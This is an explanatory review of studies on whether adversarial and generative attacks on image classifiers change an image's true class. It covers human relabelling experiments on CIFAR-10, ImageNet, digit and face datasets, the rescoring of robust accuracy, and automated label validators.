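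The clearest evidence comes from *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used PGD to attack four versions of the same network. One was trained normally, and the others were trained adversarially with ℓ2 bounds of 1, 3 and 10. The attacks could change a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by an ℓ2 distance of up to 30. Random noise of that size does not stop people from recognising objects, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

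The researchers recruited 119 people, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, crab or insect. At a distance of 30, attacks on the network trained with a bound of 3 made people choose a different category from the original about 90% of the time. Attacks on the ordinary network had very little effect on people. Results were similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

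Gaziv and colleagues also aimed attacks at particular categories. People chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Moving photographs the same distance towards real photographs of the intended category had no such effect. A robust network seems to concentrate the change on the parts of an image that matter, instead of spreading it over everything that differs between two pictures.

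Adversarial training with a bound of 3 made attacks affect people much more than training with a bound of 1, and somewhat more than training with a bound of 10. Even with the best network, the change had to be about twice as large for people as for the network to cause the same drop in correct answers. Reznik and colleagues add that attacks can transfer to people when a network shares only some of their clues, so the 90% doesn't mean that people and the network have the same boundaries between categories.

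It also does not show how often standard ImageNet tests change the label. If no value in one of these photographs changes by more than 4/255, the ℓ2 distance is at most 6.1, about a fifth of the distance used here. Even with the most effective network, attacks needed a distance of 9 before people chose the intended category 10% of the time.

Later work gives informal evidence of similar effects at the CIFAR bound. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built a robust classifier that combines predictions from several resolutions and network layers. They attacked it with perturbed CIFAR-100 photographs and themselves judged, from example images, that people could plausibly mistake the photographs for the class the classifier chose.

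Fort then showed a lecture audience two images attacked within 8/255. Most of the audience called the house a road and the sea a mountain, as the classifier had. These were only two selected images, and the audience chose from a short list of classes.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, also explains how a programming error can let an attack exceed the bound. Another group had reported an attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy to nearly zero. Each round of their attack started from the previous round's output, so up to 20 permitted changes could add up to 160/255. After a change that large, the original photograph's label is no longer plausible. With the bound enforced, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% for a stronger version of the classifier.

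### The images that fooled the best CIFAR-10 classifier

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the problem with the attacks that researchers use to rank classifiers. Their best classifier got 7,371 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images right and 2,629 wrong under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research group each labelled all 2,629 attacked images, choosing one of the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They then labelled the clean versions, for a total of 5,258 images per person. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions.

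On average, the people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 gave it to 44.12%. The people's average accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions, and each person's fell by at least 21%. So the attack had removed or disguised something that people used too, but it affected them far less than it affected the classifier, which got every one of these images wrong.

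The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, most labellers made the same mistake as the classifier. These "deceptive" images correspond to label-changed ones, and some seemed to have gained features of birds, deer or dogs. The other 443 or so are "ambiguous", which roughly means unlabelable, although the labellers had no button for "none of these".

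The rule makes it fairly easy for an image to keep its original label. If two people see a dog in an attacked photograph of a horse and the third confidently sees a horse, the image is valid, although a majority vote would change its label to "dog". GPT-4's answer also counts as much as an unsure person's, so it can make an image valid when only one person recognised it. With a majority vote among the three people, the original label would be wrong for at least as many images, and probably more.

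The labelling conditions may also have made the original class easier to guess. The labellers belonged to the research team, knew CIFAR-10, and read on the web page that the images were perturbed. They could also see their accuracy as they worked, so they may have learned to recognise the original class despite the perturbation. Strangers who just named what they saw might have disagreed with the original labels more often. On the other hand, three people are a small sample, and one careless answer can cause an image to be counted as invalid.

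### Rescoring the classifier

After people identify the bad labels, the tester has to decide how to treat them. The standard score keeps them, while Bartoldson and colleagues recommend removing the invalid images. A third option, which follows the reasoning behind human labels, is to give the classifier credit when people agree with its answer. The last two scores in the table are approximate because the number of deceptive images is rounded.

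| Treatment of the 727 invalid images | Calculation | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all of them with their inherited labels | 7,371 / 10,000 | 73.71% |
| Remove all of them | 7,371 / 9,273 | 79.49% |
| Count deceptive images as correct and ambiguous ones as errors | 7,655 / 10,000 | about 76.6% |
| Count deceptive images as correct and remove ambiguous ones | 7,655 / 9,557 | about 80.1% |

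The last option is the most consistent because it labels every image people can name with the class they see and leaves out the rest. Its result here differs by less than a point from simply removing the invalid images, so removal is a reasonable shortcut for this classifier.

The researchers estimated human accuracy in the same way. They assumed that people would get the other 7,371 images right and added the average number of correct answers on the 2,629. This gives 90.46% for all the images and 96.46% without the invalid ones. Removing the invalid images raises the classifier's score by nearly 6 points but doesn't bring it any closer to human accuracy. It is 16.8 points behind before the removal and 17.0 points behind afterwards.

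These corrections also cover only the classifier's errors. Nobody labelled attacked versions of the 7,371 photographs it got right, so any invariance-based adversarial examples among them would still count as correct. Checking only the errors can therefore raise the classifier's score but never lower it, though there may be few such examples in this test because AutoAttack doesn't search for them.

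### Why changed images gather among the failures

People disagreed with the label of 27.7% of the failures, even though the bound is so small, partly because of how an attack selects its images. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to turn into errors. A photograph counts as a failure as soon as the classifier gives a different answer for one permitted version of it, regardless of what that version shows.

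Suppose an attack could make a horse look like a dog to people. Against a weak classifier, the attack will probably find a meaningless pattern that works just as well, and people will still see a horse. A better classifier resists meaningless patterns, so a larger share of the successful attacks change what people see. A classifier that always agreed with people would be marked wrong only on images whose class had changed or disappeared, so all its "errors" would be due to bad labels.

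The share of failures that involve invalid images can grow even if the number of invalid images stays the same. If a future classifier still failed on the same 727 invalid images but on only half of the 1,902 valid ones, it would have 1,678 failures, 43% of them invalid. The number of invalid images might also rise, because an attack has fewer easy ways to fool a stronger classifier. The results of Gaziv and colleagues give this some support, but no one has repeated the CIFAR-10 count for a series of increasingly robust classifiers.

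This makes it hard to fix the benchmark by deleting a fixed list of photographs. The 727 images are attacked versions made for one classifier. An attack on another classifier might leave the same photographs clear and spoil different ones. Deleting the 727 originals for every classifier would probably favour the one whose attacked images people checked, since it got all 727 wrong. For a fair comparison, people would have to label each classifier's attacked images, which took almost 8,000 human answers for this classifier, not counting those for the clean versions.

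### The human ceiling and the predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted how robust a classifier could become with unlimited resources. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million computer-generated images, and fitted formulas to the results. One formula predicts the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. If the generated images were as good as real CIFAR-10 photographs, it would be

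L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. As N and D grow, the first two terms approach zero, but the 0.48 remains. The researchers convert the loss to accuracy under a PGD attack with

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L,

which gives 89.8% at L = 0.48. This is the predicted plateau of about 90%. An alternative formula has a minimum loss of 0.52, which would lower the plateau to 86.8%. Both results also depend on extending the conversion to losses that no trained network has reached, so the prediction could easily be off by several points.

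The plateau is very close to the 90.46% estimate for people, and Bartoldson and colleagues take this as evidence that invalid images cause the plateau. That may be partly true, but the plateau describes a hypothetical network under attacks aimed at that network, while the human estimate measures how well people classify images made to fool a different classifier, one with a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

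If the researchers had attacked an ordinary network instead, the changes would hardly have affected people, and the human estimate would have been higher. The researchers point out that this estimate does not measure how people would perform if an attack targeted them. A classifier that saw exactly what people see would face such an attack, so its score with inherited labels could be well below 90%.

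Some of the human errors also had nothing to do with the attack. People got about 89% of the clean versions right if the 25% drop is in percentage points, and about 85% if it is relative. The same calculation would then put human accuracy without an attack at only 96–97%. So 3 or 4 points of the 9.5-point shortfall in human accuracy come from photographs that people mislabel even without the attack, and the attack accounts for roughly 6.

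Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still far from either limit. The best entry in an early version of RobustBench, from March 2021, had 66.56%. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reported that the highest score on RobustBench was 75.28% and that no entry was newer than 2024. The top-scoring classifier combines WideResNet-94-16, the design used for Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, with *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that changes a network's activation functions after training.

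Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available at the time. Bad labels explain only a minority of the remaining errors. If 727 of the newer classifier's failures were also invalid, removing them would raise its score from 75.28% to 81.2%. It would still misclassify 1,745 attacked photographs whose original class people could recognise.

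## How often do image generators and editors change the class?

The attacks on photographs described so far had to stay within a small norm bound. Attacks that use an image generator usually have no such bound, and their automatic labels vary much more in quality. In the experiments below, people confirmed the label for between 4% and 94% of the images, depending on the experiment.

### Where a generated image gets its label

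A generative model turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. Similar vectors usually give similar images, so a program can change an object's shape, pose or colour by changing the vector instead of the pixels. The source of the label depends on the type of generator.

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) has one network that compresses an image into a latent vector and another that turns the vector back into an image. An attacker compresses a labelled image, changes the vector slightly and decodes it. The result has an inherited label.
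- A GAN has no source image, but if it takes a class as input, the image gets that class as its target label.
- A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. A class or a text prompt steers the process, and the class in the prompt becomes the target label. If a user instead supplies a photograph and asks in words for a new background, the result normally inherits the photograph's label.

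### One search loop, step by step

Maryam and colleagues wrote a single search program that works with all three types. Suppose a GAN receives the class "4" and a random vector, the seed, and draws a 4. The program then does the following:

1. It asks the classifier to name the seed image, and discards the seed if the answer isn't 4.
2. It makes 25 copies of the vector, adds random noise to each and generates the 25 images.
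3. It calculates the fitness of each image, which is the classifier's score for the expected class minus its highest score for any other class.
4. If the lowest fitness is below zero, it reports that image as a misclassification and stops.
5. Otherwise it keeps the 10 vectors with the lowest fitness. It creates 15 new ones by joining part of one vector to part of another and adding noise, then returns to step 3. It gives up after 250 rounds.

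The scores for all classes add up to 1. If the seed image scores 0.90 as a 4 and 0.07 as a 9, its fitness is 0.83. A later image might score 0.50 and 0.46, for a fitness of 0.04. Once an image scores 0.41 as a 4 and 0.55 as a 9, its fitness is −0.14 and the search ends.

An image can get a fitness of −0.14 in two ways. It may still be a 4, drawn in a style that the classifier misreads. Or the top of the 4 may have closed up, so that the image is now a 9 and the classifier is right. The fitness is the same in both cases because the formula uses only the classifier's scores and the expected class.

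The loop also makes larger changes when the classifier is hard to fool. Each time the best fitness fails to improve, the program doubles the size of the noise. To avoid unrealistic images, it keeps every number in the vector within the range seen during the generator's training. An image labeled 4 can still turn into a 9, because both digits are typical of the training data.

For the diffusion model, Maryam and colleagues also set how closely the image must follow the prompt. They used a value of 3.5 to create seeds and 1.4 during the search, so the prompt had less influence while the search was pushing the image away from its class.

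### What people saw in the reported errors

The study covered MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza. For each of these five tasks, the researchers took 100 seeds from each generator and ran the search twice, the second time with initial noise ten times as large.

Maryam and colleagues then recruited 364 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Two people looked at each reported error and chose a class or an option such as "not a handwritten digit". An image counted as valid if both chose a class. They used people because automated validators only check whether an image resembles the training data, not whether its label is correct.

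Across both runs, the search reported 1,819 errors. Of these images, 1,177 (65%) were valid. People confirmed 634 (35%) of the reported errors, because those images still showed the expected class. Some of the others may also be real errors, because the two raters sometimes disagreed and the classifier may have chosen a class that neither the label nor the raters gave.

The table shows the run with larger initial noise. "Valid" is a share of all reported errors, and "kept" is the share of valid images that still showed the expected class.

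| Task | VAE valid | VAE kept | GAN valid | GAN kept | Diffusion valid | Diffusion kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74% | 49% | 70% | 63% | 40% | 34% |
| SVHN | 39% | 31% | 36% | 50% | 23% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31% | 33% | 32% | 23% | 62% | 69% |
| Teddy bear | 100% | 64% | 84% | 32% | 94% | 56% |
| Pizza | 80% | 75% | 87% | 51% | 100% | 86% |

A tester needs images that pass both checks. For pizza, 63 of the diffusion model's 73 reported errors passed both (86%), but for house numbers only 4 of 95 did (4%). The GAN did almost as badly on CIFAR-10, where 5 of 69 passed (7%).

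No generator did best on every task. The diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, did best on CIFAR-10 and worst on both kinds of digits. Its developers trained it on a wide range of colour images, and Maryam and colleagues briefly fine-tuned it for each task. The VAE's good results on ImageNet are based on only 14 images of teddy bears and 25 of pizzas, because the classifier rejected most of the VAE's seeds, which were blurry.

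The diffusion model had 37 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, about seven times as many as the GAN's 5. The paper's text gives the ratio as up to 32 times, but 32 is the difference between the two counts.

Larger initial noise made little difference to the labels. People confirmed 38% of the errors from the run with smaller noise and 33% from the run with larger noise. Maryam and colleagues conclude that larger steps speed up the search without clearly harming validity or labels. But this is a weak test of how large an edit can safely be, because the program enlarges small steps when they fail and stops at the first reported error in either run. The final images in the two runs may therefore have moved about equally far from their seeds.

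The raters saw only reported errors, not the seeds, so some labels may have been wrong before the search began.

### Pulling a diffusion model in two directions

Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, did measure how often labels are wrong without an attack. Their method, ScoreAG, changes how a diffusion model removes noise. Suppose it should produce a horse that a classifier calls a deer. At each step, the direction of the change to the image x is

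∇ log p(x | horse) + s · ∇ log p(classifier answers "deer" | x),

where ∇ means the direction in which a small change raises the quantity fastest. The first term makes the image more like a horse. The second makes the classifier more confident that it sees a deer, and s sets the strength of the attack. To modify an existing photograph, ScoreAG adds a third term that keeps the result close to the original.

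Kollovieh and colleagues rely on the first term to preserve the class. But the second term is a version of classifier guidance, a technique for making diffusion models draw a chosen class. So if s is large, or if the classifier recognises deer by the same features as people do, the attack may draw an actual deer.

An edit can also preserve the class, as intended. In one example, ScoreAG removed a small fish from a photograph of a tiger shark, and the classifier's prediction changed to hammerhead. At least one pixel value changed by 188/255, far beyond any usual norm bound, but the picture still shows a tiger shark.

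The researchers had 60 people label 200 CIFAR-10 images, 50 of each kind in the table. The raters could also answer "Other / I don't know", and the majority vote became the human label.

| Images | Classifier matches label | People match label |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 98% | 100% |
| Generated, no attack | 94% | 94% |
| Real photographs modified by ScoreAG | 2% | 94% |
| Generated by ScoreAG, successful attacks only | 0% | 70% |

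The modified photographs usually kept their labels, although the average change was 36% larger than the usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10. The images ScoreAG generated from scratch kept theirs much less often. With a sample of 50 images, the true share that kept their labels could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%.

The attack probably doesn't explain the whole 30% mismatch. People rejected the labels of 6% of the images generated without an attack. The researchers kept only the attacked images that the classifier got "wrong", which raises the share of images that never showed the intended class. If the generator produces the wrong class 6% of the time and the classifier's prediction differs from the label on 20% of all images, those images alone could make up 30% of the apparent errors.

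The 94% for modified photographs may also be too high for other classifiers. The classifier in the human study got only 2% of these images right, so it was almost certainly undefended. Kollovieh and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained classifiers and reduced their accuracy to between 38% and 48%, while a standard attack within the 8/255 bound left such classifiers at 68% to 72%. ScoreAG raises s whenever an attack fails, and Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks tend to change what people see. People might therefore reject more labels in the tests where ScoreAG looks much stronger than older attacks, but nobody showed them those images.

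None of the papers behind the unrestricted attacks that Kollovieh and colleagues used for comparison included such a human study.

### What a 30% mismatch does to a success rate

Suppose an attacker generates 1,000 images and the classifier disagrees with the target label on 800 of them, which gives a reported success rate of 80%. If 30% of those 800 images don't show the target class, people confirm only 560 errors. The corrected rate depends on what the tester does with the other 240:

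- If they stay in the test as failed attacks, the success rate is 560/1,000 = 56%.
- If the tester removes them, it is 560/760 = 74%.
- If half show the class that the classifier named and half show nothing recognisable, the tester can keep the first half as failed attacks and remove the second. The rate is then 560/880 = 64%.

The last option is the most consistent, as in the rescoring of the CIFAR-10 classifier, but it requires raters to say what they see, not just whether the label is right. All three calculations leave the other 200 images unchecked.

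A mismatch of this size can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose a second attack has a reported success rate of only 65%, but people reject 6% of its successes. It then has 611 confirmed errors per 1,000 attempts, more than the first attack's 560.

### Faces that no longer look like the same person

In face verification, software decides whether two photographs show the same person. An attacker edits one photograph, and the pair keeps the label "same person". Qiu and colleagues (2019) assumed that such edits preserve identity. In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they do.

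Their attack, BoundStyle, finds a latent vector from which StyleGAN3, a GAN, reproduces the photograph almost exactly. It then moves the vector by at most a distance β to lower the software's similarity score between the face and another photograph of the same person. They compared BoundStyle with DiffPrivate, an earlier attack that uses a diffusion model.

Each of 181 people saw 30 pairs of images from two photo collections, LFW and VGG-Face, and judged whether each pair showed the same person. Ten of the pairs showed different people. The table compares the share of human answers that matched the inherited label with the average for seven undefended face recognition models on the same two collections.

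| Attack and strength | People | Software, LFW | Software, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | about 85% | 99% | 99% |
| BoundStyle, β = 1 | 65% | 93% | 81% |
| BoundStyle, β = 1.5 | 57% | 86% | 73% |
| BoundStyle, β = 2 | 48% | 74% | 60% |
| BoundStyle, β = 3 | 33% | 46% | 37% |
| DiffPrivate, strength 2 | 70% | 98% | 67% |
| DiffPrivate, strength 4 | 55% | 74% | 32% |
| DiffPrivate, strength 6 | 47% | 35% | 16% |

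The automatic labels were often wrong after editing. Even the weakest BoundStyle edit lowered people's accuracy by 20 points, and at β = 3 they judged the faces to be different people about two thirds of the time. The software recognised the edited person more often than people did at every BoundStyle strength. So the attack rarely worked on LFW when people mostly still saw the same person, and it worked well only when they no longer did.

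The kind of edit probably explains this. Shapira and colleagues found that BoundStyle's main changes include ageing, a different head pose, a different nose and a slightly different face width. People use the nose and face width, among other features, to tell strangers apart. DiffPrivate seems to also rely partly on imperceptible pixel changes, since simple filters such as JPEG compression weaken it much more than they weaken BoundStyle. That would explain why, at its highest strength, it fools the software more than it fools people.

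Shapira and colleagues acknowledge the sharp fall in human accuracy and describe the strongest settings as stress tests. But they trained their defence, StyleAT, on edits at β = 3, all with the inherited label. The training edits came from a shorter search, so people might accept more of them. At β = 3, StyleAT raised one model's accuracy on LFW from 39.5% to 50.7%. If people call most of these pairs different, that gain could become a loss when scored with human labels.

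The case for relying on human labels is less clear for faces than for digits. A digit's class depends only on how it looks, so a 3 that looks like an 8 is an 8. But an edited photograph of a woman is still a photograph of her, even if nobody recognises her. A border agency might want software that identifies her anyway, and for that purpose the inherited label is right and the human answers are wrong. About 15% of the human answers on unedited pairs must also have been wrong.

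### Edits with less room for a new class

Some edits add nothing that could form another object. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid patterns of semi-transparent coloured polygons over photographs. Six people each classified 25 photographs at every level of opacity, choosing from ten very different ImageNet classes with no time limit. ResNet-50, an ordinary network, chose from the same ten classes.

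| Opacity of the mask | 0% | 25% | 38% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People correct | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50 correct | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |

Here the inherited labels stayed correct, and most of the network's errors are real. The mask hides parts of the object without drawing a new one, and no search adjusts it to each image. However, Zimmerli and colleagues ran their main tests on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A mask that leaves a dog recognisable as a dog may still hide the details that distinguish two similar breeds, so the 93% may not apply to those tests.

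Other researchers restrict what a generator can change. In *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, Shetty, Fritz and Schiele edit an object's appearance but keep its pose and surroundings. To edit a cow, their program blends the appearances of several real cows, and the search can choose only the proportions of the blend for each part of the body. This rules out most strange results, though the blend may not look like any of the real animals. In one example, an edited bird had a brown head and a yellow circle on its body, and the software reported a dog and a frisbee. Shetty and colleagues had people check whether the edited objects kept their class.

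Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, changed the values inside a GAN's layers as well as its input. They assumed that small changes would preserve the class, so their search started with a tight limit on the size of the changes and relaxed it until the classifier gave a chosen wrong label. One of their edits made a classifier label a picture of a mountain tent as a Norwich terrier, partly by adding a rock formation in the shape of a dog. People could reasonably disagree about the right label for that picture. To deal with such cases, they had one person who didn't know the study's purpose judge the images, and they excluded those that no longer showed the original class.

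Images can also be labelled after the search. *Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) makes small changes to a VAE's latent vectors and collects the images for which a classifier's prediction differs from the source label. A program then groups similar images, such as thin 6s that the classifier classifies as 1s. A person looks at samples from each group, decides whether they are real errors and gives the whole group one label. This takes far less work than labelling every image, but it only works if all the images in a group show the same class. *Defuse* therefore samples new images only near the centre of each group.

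### Which differences come from the question

The next table compares how often people confirmed the automatic label. The rows differ in more than the kind of edit.

| Edit | Choices for raters | How answers count | Label confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon masks, 25% to 50% opacity | ten classes | average of individual answers | 97% to 93% |
| ScoreAG, modified photographs | ten classes or "other" | majority of 60 people | 94% |
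| ScoreAG, generated images | ten classes or "other" | majority of 60 people | 70% |
| Diffusion search, CIFAR-10 | ten classes or "not an object" | two people per image | 43% |
| GAN search, CIFAR-10 | ten classes or "not an object" | two people per image | 7% |
| BoundStyle faces, β = 1 to 3 | same or different | average of individual answers | 65% to 33% |

The counting rule alone can produce large gaps. Suppose each rater independently recognises the intended class in an image 80% of the time. A majority of 60 raters will almost certainly confirm the label, but two raters will both choose it only 64% of the time. Maryam and colleagues would probably have reported higher rates with a majority vote among more raters per image, but the counting rule can't fully explain a result as low as the GAN's 7%.

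Guessing gives 50% accuracy on a pair of faces but only 10% with ten classes. The 48% at β = 2 is therefore no better than guessing, while the 43% on CIFAR-10 means that people recognised many of the images.

Validity rates also depend on the answer options raters are given. For the teddy bears and pizzas, Maryam and colleagues offered the expected class, eight likely alternatives, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects", so an image of any recognisable object could pass as valid. For house numbers, raters had to see a digit. This difference may explain part of the gap between validity rates of 80–100% on ImageNet and 23–39% on SVHN.

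Finally, the studies differ in how their images were selected. The results for the two searches and for ScoreAG's generated images cover only images that appeared to fool a network, which raises the share of wrong labels. The masked photographs were a random sample, whether or not they fooled a network.

Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems. On CIFAR-10, with the same search and the same question, the diffusion model's labels were far better than the GAN's. The same raters found that ScoreAG's modified photographs kept their labels more often than its generated images did, although only the generated images were filtered for success. In the face study, where only the strength of the edit changed, human agreement fell at every step from β = 1 to β = 3.

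## Can software check the labels instead of people?

People had to give almost 8,000 answers to check the failures of a single CIFAR-10 classifier, so automating this check would save a lot of work. But a program would have to solve the classification task itself to be right about every image. Weaker checks exist, though some ignore the label and others fail on the same images as the classifier under test.

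### What a perfect check would need

Software could keep an edited image's inherited label whenever the image is close enough to its source, by some measure of distance. But by the lemma of Tramèr and colleagues described earlier, a distance that always agreed with the label oracle would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. A tester who had such a distance could classify every new image correctly by giving it the class of its nearest labelled example.

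For digits, the tester would need ten examples, one of each class. To cover unlabelable images, the tester would also need an eleventh, such as a smudge, and the distance must treat "no class" as one more class. The proof also works in reverse. Anyone with a perfect classifier can set the distance between two images to 0 if they have the same class and 1 if they don't, and this distance always agrees with the oracle.

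The same argument applies to a program that compares two images and outputs only "same class" or "different class". If it were right about every pair, a tester could use it to compare a new image with the ten examples and find the image's class. There would then be little reason to keep using the classifier under test.

However, the lemma concerns a distance that is right for all images. It doesn't rule out a check that works for one kind of edit, such as added snow, or one that is wrong 2% of the time. A check can also accept only the clear cases and leave the rest to people. And a tester has the source image and its label, which an ordinary classifier lacks.

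### Validators that redraw the image

Software testers often use a validator, a program that decides whether an image belongs to the task. Riccio and Tonella examined two of them, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder (VAE), trained on the same images as the classifier, to compress and redraw each image. The VAE redraws familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a poor copy suggests that the image doesn't belong.

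The two validators set their thresholds differently. SelfOracle measures the error in the copy. It fits a curve (a gamma distribution) to the errors on the training images and picks a threshold that only a chosen share of those errors should exceed. Riccio and Tonella set this share at 0.01%, or one training image in 10,000. DAIV calculates a fidelity score and needs a second set of images that don't belong to the task, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier. Its threshold is the score that best separates the two sets.

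Neither validator uses the label. A clear 8 resembles thousands of 8s in the training data, so the VAE redraws it well and the image passes. It gets the same score whether its label is "8" or "3". The validators can therefore catch some unlabelable images, but they can't detect that an image has changed class.

Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators on MNIST, house numbers (SVHN) and ImageNet. Each generator started from images of a single class, "5" for the digits and "pizza" for ImageNet, and produced 100 images (20 for ImageNet) that a classifier got "wrong". Two of the 220 human assessors labelled each image, and the researchers dropped images if the two disagreed about validity. The table's last column gives the share of images accepted as valid by the assessors that still showed a 5.

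| Task and generator | DAIV accepts | SelfOracle accepts | People accept | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| MNIST, DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| MNIST, Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| MNIST, Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| MNIST, DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| SVHN, DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
| SVHN, DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
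| SVHN, Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| SVHN, Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| SVHN, DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |

The problem is clearest in Sinvad's house-number images. Both validators accepted all 100 images. People agreed on 74 of them and accepted 67 of those, but only about six of the 67 still showed a 5. Most of the others were good pictures of a different digit, so the classifier may well have been right about them.

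On average, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people about validity 78% of the time. People also accepted most of the images, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with them more often, about 88% of the time when averaged in the same way. On MNIST and ImageNet, neither validator rejected any of the images that people rejected.

The validators make mistakes because they respond to texture and background rather than meaning. MNIST digits have a completely black background, so the VAEs redrew digits with a slightly grey background badly, and the validators rejected many that people could read easily. On ImageNet, the VAEs had learned to redraw so many textures that the validators accepted everything, including patchworks from Sinvad that people said showed no real object. Riccio and Tonella suggest training validators on slightly noisy images and adding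 information from people about what images show. A validator could also score an image separately for each class, as the digit-editing algorithm does, but such scores can predict the class poorly.

### Filters that compare images with words

An image-text model can compare an image with its label. The best known, CLIP, turns images and captions into lists of numbers and is trained to make the lists similar when a caption fits an image. A program can therefore compare an edited picture labeled "fox" with the caption "A picture of a fox" and remove the picture if the similarity is too low.

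*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate filter for a test in which a diffusion model gradually adds snow, fog or a cartoon style to generated images. The filter calculates four similarity scores for each image and removes the image if at least two are too low. Two scores compare the image with captions, one naming only the class and one naming the class and the change. The other two compare the image with its unchanged version, using CLIP and DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions. The filter leaves out networks trained on ImageNet because the test is meant for ImageNet classifiers.

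The test of the filter began with 24,000 images generated with snow or cartoon changes. Removing those that started from a bad image left about 18,000. Software accepted about 15,000 that classifiers recognised easily. Two people labelled each of the remaining 2,700 as "class", "partly class" or "not class", and an image counted as out of class if either person chose "not class". People accepted about 1,100 of these images as clear examples of their class.

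| Filter | Out-of-class images removed | In-class images wrongly removed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with captions only | 90% | 36% | 65% |
| Four scores | 88% | 12% | 88% |

The new filter removed far fewer good images than the caption-only filter did, which matters because the good images that filters remove are often hard to classify. The caption-only filter removed so many of them that ResNet-50, a standard classifier, seemed more robust than it was on the images that people had accepted. With no filter, it seemed less robust than it was on those images.

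The 88% figure is probably a poor guide to disputed images. The caption-only filter was correct on 90% of out-of-class images and 64% of in-class ones. It was correct on 65% overall, so nearly all the test images were in class. The test must therefore have included the easy images, whose labels no person had checked.

The new filter still let through 12% of the out-of-class images. The share of wrong labels that remains depends on how often the generator fails. If 100 of 1,000 images are out of class, the filter keeps 12 of them along with 792 in-class ones, so 1.5% of the labels are wrong. If 500 are out of class, it keeps 60 along with 440 in-class ones, so 12% are wrong. In the finished benchmark, people found 3 out-of-class images in a random sample of 300 (1%), though the true share could be nearly 3%. The benchmark kept 192,168 of the 420,000 generated images.

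Automatic labels can also be wrong much more often among the classifier's reported errors than across the whole benchmark. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a test generator that edits images with language and diffusion models. People found one wrong label in a random sample of 300 edited images, but they judged 17.3% of the images counted as classifier errors to be invalid.

### Comparing an attacked image with an unattacked one

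Another approach avoids judging the attacked image directly. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, study attacks that generate a picture from an instruction such as "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe". They don't want CLIP to check the result, because the test would then be reliable only for images that CLIP handles well. They instead require the generator to produce a second, similar image from the same instruction without the attack, called a *non-adversarial exemplar*. The attack's score is then

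relative success rate = (pairs with the exemplar right and the attacked image wrong) / (pairs with the exemplar right),

where "right" and "wrong" describe the classifier's answers. A separate score measures how similar the two images look.

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pairs, and in 60 of them the exemplar, which is made without the attack, shows something other than a canoe. The classifier correctly does not label those 60 exemplars as canoes. Of the 940 exemplars that do show canoes, it mislabels 40 and gets 900 right. The attack then changes its answer for 450 of the 900, but in 90 of these the attack has turned the canoe into another class of boat.

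The relative success rate is 450/900 = 50%. If the classifier also gives a wrong answer on the attacked image in the other 100 pairs, the ordinary success rate is 550/1,000 = 55%. Comparing with the exemplar excludes the 60 pairs in which the generator made an error on its own and the 40 in which the classifier failed to recognise a good canoe even without an attack. The 90 label changes that the attack caused still count as successes. Without them, the relative success rate would be 360/900 = 40%.

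Only the similarity score protects against label changes caused by the attack, and the lemma shows that no such score can be fully reliable. The score can still help identify poor comparisons. An earlier attack, SD-NAE, had a relative success rate of 47.4% in one test, but its attacked images had a similarity of only 0.43 to their exemplars, on a scale where 1 means identical. With such different images, a recognisable exemplar is weak evidence about the attacked image. Hu and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 62.0% and a similarity of 0.96, so its exemplars are much better evidence.

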